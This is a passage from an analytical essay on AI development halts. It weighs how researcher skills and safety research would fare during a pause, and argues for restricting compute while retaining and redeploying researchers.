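### Three kinds of halt

If governments capped the size of training runs but left research alone, most researchers would still have work, because they could test ideas on small models. A yearly loss of 10 percent might then be a reasonable guess. Researchers would also develop better methods while chips accumulated. The formula leaves out those methods, so research might restart at more than 1.8 times its old speed.

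Some of this work might not be useful later, for two reasons. First, Stein-Perlman suspected that people who specialise in scaling up training could not easily switch to inventing better algorithms. Second, some improvements help only at large scale, while others that work on small models may fail on large ones. Researchers could return after five years and find that many of the ideas they had developed in that time were wrong.

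MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research and could also limit chip production. Researchers would lose skill faster without practice or students. If know-how shrank by 33 percent a year while compute grew by only 10 percent, research would restart at a little under half its old speed. The restart would be slower than after the other two halts, mainly because the treaty would affect both chips and people.

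A government could also move the staff to safety work. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options for American regulation. As a stopgap, companies could stop improving their models and use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting option would reserve, for example, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. The remaining 5 percent would go to making models more capable, so progress would slow severely but not stop.

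According to the paper, regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, and most projects probably mix the two. The paper therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so that they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research. Its projections assume that the safety work would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent of compute directly on capability research.

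If that is right, researchers would stay in practice by doing safety work, and publishing it would put some of their tacit knowledge into writing. With a yearly loss of 5 percent and the same 40 percent growth in compute, research would restart at about twice its old speed. A halt that moves people to safety work would preserve the most skill, but it would also do the least to slow a race if the agreement collapsed.

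### Would safety research fade too?

Most advocates of a halt want time for safety research, so it would be a serious problem if safety researchers also lost their skills. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that alignment research would stagnate during a pause. In her view, the research depends on testing a method on a real system, finding out what went wrong and trying again, and researchers would only have models they could already control fairly well.

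Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI system to study. They relied on theory, philosophical argument and small experiments, most of which Belrose now considers useless or misleading. A pause would bring a similar "winter", in which researchers would come to accept plausible but false ideas because nobody could test them. If governments also had to approve safety projects in advance, the work would slow further.

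A halt would differ from the years before 2020 because researchers would normally keep existing models that can write software and run experiments, which nobody had then. Gan cites an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Extra resources could also help, depending on how people use them during the halt. Gan's scenario assumes that safety knowledge would grow about twice as fast as usual if all capability research compute moved to safety, but only half as fast as usual if all research compute went to customers.

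Belrose's argument becomes stronger as a halt gets longer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that safety research advances fastest once researchers have the system they are worried about. In his model, progress is very fast for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, moderate for several years, and very slow after that. Bostrom did not measure this pattern, but it seems plausible that people would solve the easier problems first.

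A researcher who expects little progress after the second year of a pause has a reason to leave the field, and a student has a reason to choose another subject. Many safety researchers also work for the companies that a pause would restrict, and those companies might see less need for safety researchers if they were not building stronger models. But a government that stopped AI development to gain time for safety research would have a reason to fund that research. Bostrom mentions that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might increase safety funding.

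Safety researchers also rely on the people who build frontier models to tell them how a model was trained and which of its odd behaviours are accidents. If those colleagues left, safety researchers would be less prepared for the first new model after the halt, and a burst of catch-up growth would give them little time to learn. Belrose considers sudden jumps in capability the main source of danger. A rapid restart with a depleted safety field would be worse than either alone.

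### Researchers who go elsewhere

Researchers who leave one laboratory may take their know-how to another. If only some countries paused, Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to move to projects elsewhere, and pointed out that they could work remotely. The people most willing to continue would then work under the loosest rules. Companies might also set up illegal laboratories in countries that had paused and rent chips abroad.

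In an American pause, lost know-how would soon matter because Chinese companies could catch up. Scher and colleagues think the closest one might do so in around six months. AI Futures Project estimates about a year, partly because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods, which would stop improving. An exodus of American researchers could shorten either period, especially if whole teams moved together.

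Researchers could also move into military work. Bostrom warns that a pause that exempts national security could push AI development out of civilian companies and into armed forces, with less openness and perhaps less competent work on alignment. Military work might be the only legal way for researchers to stay in their field. It would preserve skills that the pause was supposed to leave unused, and outsiders would know very little about it.

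A worldwide halt would close the foreign route, but secret projects would still be possible. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo said that about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. He thought a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. His point is reassuring for Plan A, in which open projects continue for most of the time. In a complete halt, even a slow secret project could take the lead because the open projects would have stopped.

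The square-root formula gives a rough idea of how slow a secret project might be. A project with 1 percent of the world's compute and all of the field's know-how would run at a tenth of the field's old speed. In five years it would make about six months of progress, if its compute did not grow. With only a tenth of the know-how, it would make about two months. Limits on chips cause most of the slowdown in this example, but keeping experienced people out of the project would still cut its progress by two thirds.

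People are harder to track than data centres. A reader of *AI 2040* warned that limiting giant clusters might not be enough if AI researchers could still communicate. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find banned research. These methods would work better if former researchers had decent jobs, because those researchers would have less reason to join a secret project and more to lose by keeping quiet about one.

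### Keep the teams or let them scatter?

Someone who expects a halt to end as planned has good reason to see lost know-how as a drawback. Experienced people would be better at repeating an old training run, noticing when a new model behaved strangely and deciding when to stop. Governments could pay them to stay in the field, much as American military chiefs demanded for weapons scientists in 1963. Keeping 5,000 people would cost roughly $2.5 billion a year, as calculated earlier, so money would not be the main obstacle for a large country.

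But skilled teams would also make it easier to break the agreement. AI Futures Project compares compute left unused under an international deal to "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff if the deal dissolved. A government with a complete team could use that compute at once, while one whose researchers had scattered would first have to find and retrain them. This delay is useful to anyone who thinks the halt will probably collapse. Retained staff would also have an interest in ending the halt, whereas Heninger expects an industry under a ban to lose money and influence.

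However, forgetting is an unreliable way to slow a restart. Inspectors can count chips but can't measure how much another country's researchers remember, so two governments could not safely rely on each other's ignorance. Each might keep a hidden team in case the other did, and the loss would then fall mainly on countries that kept their promises. Some of the know-how would also remain in AI models after staff left. Even if forgetting did delay a restart, a larger burst of development could follow, with less experienced people in charge.

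It therefore seems better to restrict compute and retain the researchers. Governments could limit the stock of chips, move experienced researchers to published safety work, and raise the permitted size of training runs in steps. AI Impacts recommends raising such a ceiling gradually rather than removing it all at once. Each step would let staff relearn at a manageable scale and leave less unused compute available for a sudden jump.

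Retention pay is harder to recommend for a halt of several decades. It cannot stop people from retiring, so governments would have to keep training successors in skills they might never use. A country that wanted AI development never to resume would have no reason to do that. For a halt of about five years, or one of unknown length, there is a practical argument for starting with retention, because a government can dissolve a team later but may not be able to get junior researchers back if they leave in the first few months.
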